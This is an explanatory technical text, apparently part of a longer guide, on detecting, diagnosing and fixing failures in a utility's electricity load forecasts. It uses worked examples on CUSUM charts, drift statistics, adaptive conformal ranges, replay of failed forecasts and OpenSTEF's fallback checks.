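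The six-hour rule would catch Monday's frozen sensor on Monday, four days before the failure. It would also raise a false alarm on a foggy night when the temperature really doesn't change. The utility can choose the number of hours by checking how long past readings stayed flat, but it has to use the raw records because engineers removed the stuck readings from the cleaned ones.

A batch of readings can also be unusual when no single reading is. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two batches by finding the temperature at which they differ most. If 20% of last June's readings were below 15°C and 45% of this June's are, the gap there is 25 percentage points. The population stability index (PSI) sorts the readings into bands instead:

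PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 50% of temperatures were below 15°C, 40% were from 15°C to 25°C and 10% were above 25°C, and the shares are now 30%, 40% and 30%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.10 + 0 + 0.22 = 0.32. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

Neither figure measures harm to the forecasts. With 100 independent readings in each batch, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap must exceed about 19 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 in each, 1.9 points is enough, so a utility with a lot of data will get alarms for trivial changes. Successive temperatures also aren't independent, which produces more false alarms. Seasons can cause unnecessary alarms too. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) points out that electricity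 demand shows seasonal shifts, abrupt weather-driven changes and recurring regimes all at once. A utility that compared each month with the one before would get an alarm every spring for a change that its model handles well, so it should compare June with earlier Junes instead.

Batch tests are also slow, because one hot day in a month of thirty changes the share of days below any given temperature by at most about 3 percentage points. To prepare for the first day of a heat wave, the utility needs a simpler rule, such as an alarm whenever tomorrow is forecast to be hotter than any day in the training data.

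Some harmful changes leave the inputs looking normal. Vrbančič and colleagues distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome doesn't, from concept drift, in which the relationship changes. Suppose thousands of households install air conditioners over the winter. Temperatures and loads look ordinary all spring, but on the first 30°C day the load is 80 MW above the forecast. Checks on the temperature readings could not have given a warning, because 30°C is well within the range the model was trained on.

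### Uncertainty and disagreement

Many forecasting models can give an expected size of error along with each forecast. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the utility can convert their standard deviation into the chance of exceeding its 50 MW reserve:

| Predicted standard deviation of the error | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|
| 15 MW | 0.1% |
| 20 MW | 1.2% |
| 30 MW | 10% |
| 40 MW | 21% |

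The utility could then buy extra reserve whenever the chance is above, for example, 5%. This works only if the predicted uncertainty rises and falls with the real errors. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested uncertainty estimates on six forecasting benchmarks. Estimates that tracked the real errors usually made the forecast ranges narrower without making them less reliable. One that didn't track them produced ranges that missed the actual value too often.

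This kind of signal can easily miss a stuck sensor. If the sensor keeps reporting 18°C, a value that appeared hundreds of times in the training data, the model predicts a small error.

Comparing several models helps if they depend on different things. On the Friday of the frozen sensor, the main model forecasts 1,000 MW because the sensor reports 18°C. The fallback, which copies last Friday's load, also forecasts about 1,000 MW because last Friday was mild. Both are 100 MW too low, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. A third model that uses the next town's thermometer would forecast nearly 1,100 MW, and the difference would give staff a reason to investigate.

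*When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability of future events. The system may rely on its search-based forecaster only when the evidence is strong and the sources of evidence disagree little. In one evaluation of 1,077 questions, the system never chose that forecaster, so the result can't show whether low disagreement is a sign of a good forecast.

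### Learned monitors

Developers can train a second model to estimate the chance that the first will fail, instead of choosing a rule by hand. For simulated networks, the failure monitor in *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems* estimates the probability that the forecast error will exceed a threshold within the next several steps. Its inputs include recent errors, disagreement among copies of the forecasting model, and estimates of how an error would grow as the model uses its own predictions as inputs.

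The growth estimate comes from the forecasting model's own equations:

next error = growth factor × current error + new error added at this step

In a network, the growth factor is a matrix because an error at one point can affect many others, but a single number shows the idea. Suppose a load model forecasts hour by hour, starts with a 10 MW error and adds no new ones. After four steps, the error grows to about 51 MW if the growth factor is 1.5, but shrinks to less than 1 MW if it is 0.5. Recent errors and disagreement could look the same in both cases.

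The monitor outperformed a simpler one mostly because it had growth estimates. Giving the simpler monitor the same estimates narrowed the gap between their scores on oscillators from 0.09 to 0.04, which was too small to distinguish from chance. There was also no benefit when the oscillators didn't influence one another. A utility whose model forecasts all of tomorrow in one step would gain little from the growth estimates.

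A learned monitor also needs examples of failures, and the utility has only six a year. The digital-twin study avoided this shortage by simulating its networks and setting the threshold at a fixed percentile of the training errors. The utility could train its monitor to predict errors above 30 MW, which are more common, but their causes may differ from those of 100 MW errors.

### Calibration and discrimination

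A monitor that gives probabilities of forecast failure can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. It is calibrated if failures occur as often as it predicts, so that the forecast fails on about one in ten of the days it rates at 10%. It discriminates if it gives higher probabilities to days when the forecast fails than to days when it doesn't.

Here are three monitors for the utility, which has failures on 1.6% of days:

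| Monitor | Probability it gives | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6% every day | Yes | No |
| F | 9% on the 60 hottest days, 0.2% on the others | Yes, if 5 or 6 failures fall on hot days | Partly |
| G | 30% on days that fail, 20% on days that don't | No | Perfectly |

Monitor E is well calibrated but useless to staff, because it reports the same 1.6% chance of failure every day. Monitor G's probabilities are far too high, but an alarm set at 25% would catch every failure with no false alarms. Developers can often correct bad calibration by comparing past probabilities with what happened and rescaling them, but rescaling can't make a constant probability distinguish one day from another. A detector therefore needs discrimination first, although the utility also needs calibration if it wants to weigh the chance of failure against the cost of extra reserve.

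The AUROC measures discrimination, as it did for the sepsis model. It is 50% for Monitor E and about 87% for Monitor F. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination. The two monitors have almost the same Brier score, 0.016 for Monitor E and 0.015 for Monitor F, because nearly all days are ordinary and both monitors give those days a low probability.

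Wang's results show that a forecaster can have a good Brier score and still be poorly calibrated. A hypothetical forecaster that used the answers to pick the best available method for each question had the best Brier score in the comparison (0.120) and the worst calibration error (0.237). Among the usable systems, the one with the best Brier score (0.185) had a calibration error of 0.065, while another with a slightly worse Brier score (0.188) had an error of only 0.023.

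### A CUSUM chart by hand

Once the actual load is known, staff can check the forecast directly. They could use a Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm whenever a single error exceeds three standard deviations. This works well for large errors but is slow to reveal a small, steady one. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the errors from day to day, so a steady bias accumulates.

First, staff divide each error by its usual standard deviation to get z (after subtracting the usual average error, if it isn't zero). They then keep two running totals:

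Upper sum = max(0, yesterday's upper sum + z − k)

Lower sum = max(0, yesterday's lower sum − z − k)

The upper sum grows when forecasts are too low, and the lower sum grows when they are too high. Subtracting k each day stops ordinary errors from accumulating. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit h. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises setting k to half the shift, in standard deviations, that users want to detect quickly, and its example uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

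Suppose the utility's errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 20 MW. On day 4 a small data centre connects to the grid and adds a steady 30 MW to the load.

| Day | Error (MW) | z | Upper sum | Lower sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | −24 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 34 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 26 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
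| 7 | 22 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 8 | 36 | 1.8 | **5.4** | 0 |

The chart signals an alarm on day 8, although no error has exceeded the 50 MW reserve. It also gives an estimate of the bias. The upper sum has been above zero for five days, so the estimate is 20 × (0.5 + 5.4 / 5), or about 32 MW, which is close to the true 30 MW.

The utility was a little lucky to get the warning before a failure. A 30 MW bias gives about a 16% chance of exceeding the reserve each day and a 58% chance of at least one failure in five days.

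The textbook gives the average number of observations before an alarm for both kinds of chart. In the utility's terms:

| Steady bias | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 days | 465 days |
| 10 MW | 155 days | 38 days |
| 20 MW | 44 days | 10 days |
| 40 MW | 6.3 days | 4.0 days |
| 60 MW | 2.0 days | 2.6 days |
| 100 MW | 1.0 days | 1.7 days |

A CUSUM chart detects small biases much faster than a limit on single errors does, but it detects large ones slightly more slowly, so users often run both. For the utility's 100 MW failures, the limit on single errors is the better tool.

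Simpler rules can produce many more false alarms. Gorman's rule raises an alert after three straight weeks of high forecasts. If errors are equally likely to be high or low, this happens by chance about every 14 weeks. The size of the errors helps distinguish chance from a real change. In a 2025 article on UK inflation, Hendry and a co-author argue that a run of increasingly large errors in the same direction most likely comes from a sudden shift. Commercial software often uses a tracking signal, the sum of the errors divided by their average size. According to SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model*, its retail software sends the person in charge a message to check the model when this signal exceeds a set limit.

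The 465-day figure applies when errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Real errors often don't meet these conditions, and false alarms may then come much sooner. *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) sets the limit by simulation instead. The utility could do the same by replaying stretches of its own ordinary errors in random order and raising h until false alarms average one a year. CUSUM charts can also track whether a monitor's probabilities stay calibrated, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) shows.

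### Errors that hide a change

Grundy and colleagues argue for charting the forecast errors rather than the load itself, because a good model has already removed the seasons and trends that make changes hard to find. They simulated seasonal data with a change part-way through, 1,000 times for each set-up. When the average level changed, charting the errors of a standard statistical model (ARMA) found the change more often and much sooner than charting the raw data. Both approaches kept false alarms low.

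They also tried the method on real records, including the monthly share of emergency admissions in participating English hospitals that involved gallstones. An earlier analysis of the full data had found a change of trend in 2017. The chart of errors raised an alarm four months after that change, and a chart of squared errors did so after two. A method that fits a new seasonal model to the data after the change would have needed at least 24 months.

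The other series came from a Royal Mail delivery office, for which the researchers had only the daily forecast errors for the second half of 2020. Both charts raised an alarm on 2 December, which Grundy and colleagues take as the start of the Christmas peak. Without parcel volumes, they couldn't date the start of the peak independently, so this case doesn't show how long after it the alarms came.

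Tracking squared errors is useful because errors can grow without becoming biased. If the utility's errors alternated between 45 MW too high and 45 MW too low, the ordinary CUSUM sums would keep falling back to zero, but a chart of squared errors would soon raise an alarm.

Changes are harder to detect when the model adapts quickly. Exponential smoothing, for example, moves each new forecast part of the way towards the latest actual value. If it moves halfway and the load rises by 30 MW, the average errors are 30, 15, 7.5 and 3.75 MW on successive days, and the CUSUM chart probably never raises an alarm. Grundy and colleagues consider an alarm unnecessary if the model has fully adjusted, because its forecasts are good again.

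If the main meter starts to read 300 MW too high but the load has not changed, an adapting model soon learns to forecast the false readings. Staff calculate the forecast errors from the same meter, so the errors look fine after a few days, even though the utility is scheduling 300 MW more than the city needs. Only a comparison with another source, such as the total output of the power stations, would reveal the fault.

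### Ranges that widen after a miss

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a range around each forecast. The utility takes its last 100 errors, ignores their signs and puts them in order. If the 90th smallest is 34 MW, a forecast of 1,000 MW gets a range of 966 to 1,034 MW. The actual load will fall inside with a probability of 90/101, or about 89%, as long as the days are exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally likely in any order. (Statisticians call this probability "coverage". It has nothing to do with the coverage of failures.)

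Daily loads aren't exchangeable, because hot days come together and the city changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, solve part of this problem by adjusting the range after each outcome:

new working miss rate = old working miss rate + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the load fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. A lower working miss rate gives a wider range. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, three misses in a row have this effect:

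| After | Working miss rate | Next range is based on |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 10% | The 90th percentile of past errors |
| One miss | 5.5% | The 94.5th percentile |
| Two misses | 1% | The 99th percentile |
| Three misses | −3.5% | No limit |

When the working rate falls below zero, the method gives an unlimited range, which can't miss but doesn't help schedule power stations. Each hit then raises the rate by half a point, so the ranges stay unlimited for about a week.

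Gibbs and Candès prove that over T days the actual miss rate differs from the target by no more than

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting miss rate. The proof needs no assumptions about the data, because the rule itself makes too many misses impossible. But the limit is loose at first. With the step size of 0.005 that they used in their experiments, it allows a gap of 50 percentage points after a year and takes about 50 years to fall to one point. With a step of 0.05, the gap is at most 5 points after a year, at the cost of ranges that swing more widely.

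Results in practice are usually much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and the adaptive ranges performed well for all of them. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, ranges that didn't adapt failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones still contained close to the intended 90% of values over two-year windows. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites a study of European electricity prices in which a related correction raised the share of prices inside the range from about 74% to the intended 80%.

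None of this guarantees that the range will be right on a particular day. Suppose the city has 36 hot days a year, and the load falls outside the range on all of them and inside it on the other 329. The hit rate is 90%, as intended, but the range is wrong on the days the utility needs it most. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that even ranges that ignore the data can meet the long-run target. For example, a range that is unlimited on nine days out of ten and empty on the tenth would meet it. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, a 90% guarantee for each individual forecast is impossible unless the ranges can be infinitely wide on average.

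The method is most useful as a detector during long spells of trouble. The utility can treat a range wider than ±50 MW as a warning about the next day. But the range widens only after a miss, so it gives no warning of the first bad day. With the smaller step size, three misses in a row lower the working rate only from 10% to 8.7%, so a three-day spell ends before the range widens much.

All methods that depend on outcomes are weaker when outcomes are slow to arrive. The utility knows its load every evening, but it must wait ten years to check a forecast of demand ten years ahead against the outcome. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends the method to late outcomes and finds that the method's accuracy at any one time depends on how much conditions have changed during the delay.

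### Running several detectors

Different faults need different detectors:

| Cause of trouble | Before the forecast | With the forecast | After the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen temperature sensor | Rule for flat readings | A model that uses another sensor | Limit on single errors |
| Record heat | Weather forecast outside the training range | Models may disagree | Limit on single errors |
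| New data centre | A phone call from its owner | Probably nothing | CUSUM chart |
| Faulty main load meter | Comparison with power station output | Probably nothing | Nothing, if the model adapts |

The utility would want most of these detectors, but their false alarms add up. If five detectors each raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, independently of one another, at least one will do so on 4.9% of ordinary days. The share of alarms that are true then falls back to about 23%, unless the extra detectors also catch more failures. The utility can raise each detector's limit, or have staff quickly check the weaker signals and reserve automatic action for the stronger ones.

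### Testing a detector with injected faults

Engineers can test a detector before deployment by injecting faults into a copy of the system. For example, they can take raw historical data, freeze the temperature reading at a random hour, and run both the forecaster and the detector. They record whether the forecast fails, whether an alarm goes off, and whether it goes off in time to change the schedule. Then they repeat the test with other dates and other faults. Benchmarks such as TS-Fault offer ready-made faults, though many of TS-Fault's are so large that almost any detector would catch them. Injecting temperature drifts of 1°C, 2°C and so on up to 6°C is more informative because it shows the smallest drift that the detector catches reliably.

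To simulate the data centre, engineers have to add its 30 MW to the recorded loads from a certain date onwards, so that the change affects both the outcomes and the later inputs. Introducing faults into the inputs doesn't test for changes in the city like this one.

They also have to run the detector on unaltered days to count false alarms. If it raises no alarm on 300 independent unaltered days, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the false-alarm rate is below 1%.

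A detector can look much better in testing than in operation, because faults are far more common in the test. Suppose engineers test the detector on 100 days with harmful faults and 100 ordinary days, and it catches 90% of the faults with a 5% false-alarm rate. It raises 90 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are true. In the utility's live system, 23% of the same detector's alarms would be true. A test with injected faults can measure the share of faults caught, but not how often faults occur in operation.

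Like the recovery drills, the injected-fault test leaves out faults that nobody has thought of, and the day's staff may know that a test is under way. A shadow run on the live feed avoids both problems and gives a realistic count of false alarms. But a shadow run would include only about six failures a year. Even if the detector caught all six, the utility could say with 95% confidence only that the detector catches at least 61% of failures, so it needs the injected-fault test as well.

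## How can the cause of a failure be found?

An alarm usually shows that forecasts are failing, but not why. Suppose that on a Wednesday in January the utility forecasts a load of 880 MW, and the actual load is 1,000 MW. The error is 120 MW, or 12%, which is far more than the reserve. Here are four possible causes:

| Cause | What happened | Remedy | Effect of retraining the model |
|---|---|---|---|
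| Frozen meter | The north district's load meter sticks at 200 MW while the district uses 320 MW | Repair the meter and its readings | Harmful, because the model learns from false readings |
| Lasting change in demand | A data centre that uses 120 MW opens | Retrain on the new loads | Helpful |
| Software change | An update gives the model today's temperature in place of tomorrow's | Undo the update | None, because the live input is still wrong |
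| Rare cold spell | The city is colder than on any day in the training data | Hold more reserve and adjust forecasts by hand | Slight, because it adds only a few cold days |

If engineers retrain the model on a month of readings from a meter stuck at 200 MW, it learns that the north district uses 200 MW in any weather. It may then keep forecasting too little demand after they fix the meter. A program that retrains the model whenever errors rise would use the faulty readings without anyone noticing.

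### Replaying the failed forecast

The utility can separate these causes by rerunning Wednesday's forecast under different conditions. It needs the inputs exactly as they arrived, including the weather forecast, and the versions of the model and software it used at the time.

1. Reproduce the forecast from the saved inputs. If the result isn't 880 MW, the records are incomplete or something changed the figure after the model produced it.
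2. Replay it with repaired inputs, one at a time and then all together.
3. Compare it with forecasts from the previous version and from a simple baseline, such as last week's load.
4. Locate the error by hour, region and variable.

Here are the results for two of the causes, in megawatts. Staff know the true load from the power stations' output, so they can detect the error even when a meter is frozen.

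| Forecast for Wednesday (actual load 1,000) | Frozen meter | New data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Saved inputs, current version | 880 | 880 |
| Suspect meter readings repaired | 995 | 880 (nothing to repair) |
| Actual temperature in place of the weather forecast | 885 | 885 |
| Previous version | 878 | 884 |
| Last week's load | 990 | 882 |

In the frozen meter case, repairing one input removes 115 MW of the 120 MW error. The previous version makes the same error, so the latest update did not cause it. Last week's load is a good forecast of Wednesday's, so Wednesday was an ordinary day. The region and the variable are already known from the replay.

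With the data centre, nothing in the replay helps, and even last week's load is far too low as a forecast, so either the city has changed or the day was unusual. The utility issues only one figure a day, so staff can't split the error by hour, but they can compare Wednesday's hourly loads with the previous Wednesday's. They find about 120 MW extra in the east district at every hour, including 3 a.m., and almost none elsewhere. A cold spell would have raised the load in every district. A phone call to the new customer would confirm that the change is permanent.

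The software fault would show up in the third step, because the previous version would forecast about 990 MW from the same raw data.

Replays are harder to interpret when two faults occur together. Suppose repairing a meter alone removes 30 MW of the error, undoing an update alone removes 40 MW, and doing both removes all 120 MW. The remaining 50 MW comes from the interaction between the faults, which staff would find only by testing both repairs together.

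The weather forecast is worth replaying separately. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Guessing Mother Nature's Next Move* (2005) lists it as one of three typical sources of short-term error, along with load measurement and the load model. Outsiders can do much less because they lack the inputs. *Targeted Residual Analysis* examined a US grid operator's errors using only its published forecasts and actual loads. It found that most of the errors fell between 1 and 4 a.m. and suggested three general sources, including deliberate distortion, but could not test them by replaying a forecast.

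### A cold spell in practice

*Winter Storm Elliott Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) explains why PJM, which operates a large power grid in the eastern United States, underestimated peak load by about 8% on 23 December 2022 and 9% the next day. The temperature fell by 29°F in 12 hours, breaking the previous record of 22°F, just before a holiday weekend. The model had not been trained on such a combination.

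PJM had to correct its estimate of the forecast error before it could explain the error. Its first estimate was 10%, because it did not yet know how much load customers had cut at its request. The peak on the 23rd was about 135,000 MW with these cuts and, on preliminary figures, about 140,000 MW without them. The forecast was about 127,000 MW, so the error was about 8,000 MW or 13,000 MW, depending on which peak is treated as the actual load.

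The bad forecast was also not the main cause of the emergency. PJM had expected about 156,000 MW of generation to be available, enough to cover the higher load, but up to 47,000 MW of it was on forced outage. Some power station owners argued that a better forecast would have brought more slow-starting plants into service. PJM estimated their capacity at about 3,000 MW. PJM was judging its own forecast, but even if the owners were right, a perfect forecast would have replaced only a small part of the missing power.

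### Splitting a rise in error

Replay works best for a single bad day. If the average error has been rising for months, the utility can use statistics to estimate how much of the rise comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and load.

Investigators should first check that a rise in failures isn't due to chance. A system that averages six independent failures a year will have nine or more in about 15% of years. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) includes this check in a procedure for credit-scoring models. Validators look for causes only if a drop in performance is clearly larger than sampling noise and exceeds a set limit.

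Suppose the utility compares two Januaries:

| Days | Share last January | Share this January | Average error last January | Average error this January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 20% | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| Cold | 20% | 80% | 20 MW | 40 MW |
| All | 100% | 100% | 12 MW | 34 MW |

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the standard two-part split, which in words is:

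Rise in error = (old errors at the new mix − old errors at the old mix) + (new errors at the new mix − old errors at the new mix)

With last January's errors and this January's weather, the average error would have been 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18 MW. So 6 MW of the 22 MW rise comes from more cold days, and 16 MW comes from larger errors on cold days.

The answer depends on the order of the two steps. If we change the errors first and the weather second, the changed relation accounts for only 4 MW and the weather for 18 MW. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead compare old and new errors on a shared mix of inputs that are common in both periods:

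Rise in error = [S(r₀) − P(r₀)] + [S(r₁) − S(r₀)] + [Q(r₁) − S(r₁)]

Here r₀ and r₁ are the model's average errors for a given input in the old and new periods. P, Q and S denote averages over the old, new and shared mixes. The shared mix gives each kind of day a weight proportional to pq / (p + q), where p and q are that kind's shares of the old and new mixes. Mild and cold days both get 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.16, so the shared mix is half mild and half cold.

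| Part | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| More of the harder days that both periods contain | 15 − 12 | 3 MW |
| Changed relation between inputs and load | 25 − 15 | 10 MW |
| Days that were rare or absent before | 34 − 25 | 9 MW |

The changed relation therefore accounts for 16, 4 or 10 MW of the same rise, depending on the method. All three methods show that something changed on cold days, which is more useful to know than the exact share.

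With dozens of inputs, nobody can sort the days into two groups by hand. Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict from a day's inputs whether the day belongs to the old or the new period. The days it classifies with the least confidence get the most weight in the shared mix.

The researchers tested the method on models that use census data to predict whether someone has a job. They had created or chosen each difference between the training data and the target population, so they knew what the method should find.

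| Training data | Accuracy on the target population | Main source of the drop | Remedy | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education (target: Maryland) | 61% | Changed relation | Add education as an input | 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 66% | People unlike those in the training data | Collect data on all ages | 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 69% | Changed mix of people | Give the under-represented ages more weight | 80% |

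### What the split leaves out

The method can compare old and new errors only for conditions that occurred in both periods. Suppose last January had no cold days, so the average error was 10 MW. The shared mix then contains only mild days, on which nothing has changed, and the method attributes the whole 24 MW rise to "days that were rare or absent before". The model may always have been bad in the cold, or people may have started heating their homes differently, and no calculation can distinguish the two without old cold days. PJM faced much the same problem in December 2022. Wang handles missing overlap by giving separate terms to groups of borrowers that appear in only one period, so that validators don't blame the model for a product it was never tested on.

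A changed relation can also come from faulty measurement rather than a change in the city. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error among its possible causes. If a temperature sensor sticks at 18°C during a heat wave, the records show high loads on mild days, and the split attributes the error to a changed relation. New air conditioners could give the same result. Staff who retrained the model in response to a sensor fault would be using false readings, so they should check and repair the inputs before using the method. Wang's procedure, which the paper tests only in simulations, has the same problem. It treats whatever remains after adjusting for customers and inputs as consistent with a deteriorating model, but unmeasured faults can also contribute to that remainder.

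If the inputs are sound, the utility can check whether load now responds differently to weather. *Diagnosing Changes in Zonal Load Response to Temperature and Irradiance* fits separate models for each year from 2000 to 2023 in 75 US grid areas and compares how load depends on temperature and sunlight. If the utility did this and found that each degree of cold added 8 MW last year and 12 MW this year, it would have good reason to retrain its model.

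Two newer methods are designed to identify the variables responsible for a failure. In one, Singh and colleagues first test whether performance has dropped unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup, even if the average has barely changed. They then test which variables could explain the drop. The method flags any variable the data can't rule out, so a small dataset can produce a long list of candidates, and an expert still has to check them.

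*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for a small set of inputs whose relation to the outcome has changed. In one case, correcting the model for six inputs recovered all of the lost performance. Reweighting the old data to match the new data recovered at most 15% of the loss and sometimes made performance worse, probably because there was too little data. The paper tests whether a small correction restores performance and doesn't claim that the relation changed only for those inputs, so a successful correction doesn't necessarily identify the cause.

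### Planted failures in retail forecasts

Planted failures can test diagnostic checks as well as detectors. Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, did this with models that output sales forecasts and the amount of each forecast attributed to a promotion. The audit concerns explanations of forecasts, not the causes of forecast errors, but it is relevant to staff who rely on a model's explanation to find a fault.

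Iyer generated store data in which the true effect of every price cut, promotion and display was known. Some models received scrambled prices or promotion records in training, so that they couldn't learn those effects. In a second set of data, merchants promoted products in weeks when demand was already high. Eight checks, six of them with pass marks fixed in advance, gave these results:

| Problem | What exposed it | What missed it |
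|---|---|---|
| Scrambled prices | Testing whether a deeper price cut raises the forecast | Comparison with actual sales |
| Scrambled promotion records | Comparing each separate effect with a second model's | Comparison of the total effect, and comparison with actual sales |
| Promotions in busy weeks | None of the checks | Comparisons with sales and with a second model |
| A lasting price change treated like a temporary sale | Comparison with the measured effect of lasting price changes | All the other usable checks |

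When merchants ran promotions in busy weeks, the main neural network overestimated the effect of the promotions by 33% to 40%. A second model, built from decision trees, overestimated it by a similar 26%. Both were trained on data that mixed the effect of the promotion with the demand that would have existed anyway.

The checks were also sometimes wrong. The decision-tree model failed the price test even when its prices were correct and its stated effects were close to the truth. The check of separate effects was added after the first results, so it needs a fresh test. Another check, which randomises parts of the network, failed some correct models and passed broken ones, and Iyer stopped using it as evidence.

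Validation accuracy would not have revealed the exaggerated promotions, because the network forecast more accurately on that dataset than on the one with random promotions. Across 703 versions of the models on real retail data, the number of checks a version passed was almost unrelated to its accuracy (rank correlation 0.02).

Changing the temperature in a replay from −5°C to −15°C shows the utility's staff how the model responds to cold. To learn how the city responds, they need loads from real cold days there or in a similar city.

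### Confidence that doesn't rank diagnoses

Software can also propose the cause. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (Henry, Pradhan and Choukir, 2026) describes a system in which language models diagnose Wi-Fi faults from recorded network traffic. About 77% of its diagnoses were correct, but it reported a confidence of exactly 0.95 in 74 of 104 cases. Its confidence scores were no better than chance at separating correct diagnoses from wrong ones (AUROC 49%), so an engineer couldn't use them to choose which diagnoses to check.

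A score based on agreement between repeated runs and the validity of the cited evidence did somewhat better, at 60%. Henry and colleagues also tested whether diagnoses were more reliable when their evidence was closely connected. None of the six signals they tested helped after they accounted for recording size and the number of signals. Diagnoses with closely connected evidence had seemed more reliable before these adjustments, but larger recordings contained more connected evidence and were also easier to diagnose. The study had 103 cases from a single field, so it could have missed a small benefit.

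The same paper shows why it is dangerous to treat missing evidence as evidence that nothing is wrong. On a dataset of diseases and symptoms, a method that counted every unreported symptom as absent fell from 100% accuracy to 36% when only a fifth of the symptoms were reported. A method that allowed for unreported symptoms still got 73% right. These accuracies are optimistic because the methods were tested on the cases they learned from, but the gap between them is still useful evidence. The utility would make the same mistake if it received no alerts from a monitor with a broken data link and concluded that nothing was wrong.

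### Grading a diagnosis

A diagnosis should be graded first on whether it names the correct cause, not just the place where the trouble appeared. In *AgentTrace* (2026), a language model tried to identify the step at which a group of AI agents first went wrong. Of its 173 wrong answers, 47.4% named the step where the error became visible. The utility would make the same mistake if it blamed the load model for a forecast that a frozen meter had spoiled.

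The share of correct answers needs a baseline. If four of the utility's six failures come from frozen sensors, someone who always answers "frozen sensor" is right 67% of the time without looking at any data. Henry and colleagues found a similar problem in a set of 451 faults planted in a ticket-booking system. A method that never read the alarms ranked the faulty service first in 89% of cases, while a version that used them did so in 53%. The system maps had been built around the planted faults, so the layout alone was enough to identify the faulty service.

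A diagnosis should also score lower if it names causes without support. Suppose a frozen meter caused the failure, and the diagnosis lists the meter, new demand and a software update. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) measures both recall, the share of true causes that a diagnosis names (here 100%), and precision, the share of named causes that are true (here 33%). *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) also grades the reasoning, and its list of failures includes unsupported causal links and events in the wrong order. A correct answer reached by bad reasoning may be luck, so the utility should ask for the replay that supports each claim and accept "unknown" when there isn't one.

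Diagnosis time also matters, and should be measured from the alarm to the first finding that settles which remedy to use. If repairing the north meter's readings restores the forecast in a replay, staff can correct tomorrow's schedule without knowing whether damp or a loose wire stopped the meter. A diagnosis made after the schedule closes can't prevent the next day's failure, though a good fallback gives staff more time to investigate.

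## How is a working forecast restored?

Once staff know which fault spoiled a forecast, they have to choose a remedy.

| Remedy | Fault it suits | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Repair or replace an input | A frozen or missing sensor | The substitute has the same fault |
| Switch to the fallback forecaster | A sudden fault in the model or its inputs | Today is very unlike last week |
| Return to an earlier version | A bad update | The city has changed since that version |
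| Recalibrate, by adding the recent average error to each forecast | A steady bias | The cause ends but the correction stays |
| Retrain the model | A lasting change in demand | The new data are false |
| Hand over to a person | A rare event, such as record cold | There are too many forecasts or too little time |
| Withhold the forecast | No usable data | Users need a figure by a deadline |

### OpenSTEF's checks and fallbacks

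OpenSTEF is open-source software for forecasting the load on electricity grids. *Reliability and Fallback*, a guide for its users, begins with a frozen meter that keeps sending the same value, so the data feed looks healthy. The software checks the data before it makes a forecast. It raises an error if the load has stayed constant for 24 hours or if more than half the expected load readings are missing. The second check is needed because a model built from decision trees will still produce a number when 60% of its inputs are missing.

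By default, the first check detects only meters stuck at zero. Unless somebody had changed that setting, it would miss the utility's north district meter, which stuck at 200 MW while the district was using 320 MW. Even with the setting changed, the utility might issue a bad forecast during the 24-hour wait. Cutting the wait to an hour would cause false alarms at factories that run steadily and at solar panels under cloud.

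When a check fails, the user's program has to catch the error and choose a fallback, because the software does not change models by itself. For a stuck meter, the guide suggests forecasting zero or, optionally, the median of past loads. For sparse data, it suggests a constant range based on the available readings. If less than 5% of the load data is available, the software makes no forecast.

Zero is a sensible forecast for a single connection that may have closed down, but not for a city district. If the utility forecast each district separately and added up the results, a zero for the north would make the total 320 MW too low, compared with 120 MW too low if it relied on the frozen meter.

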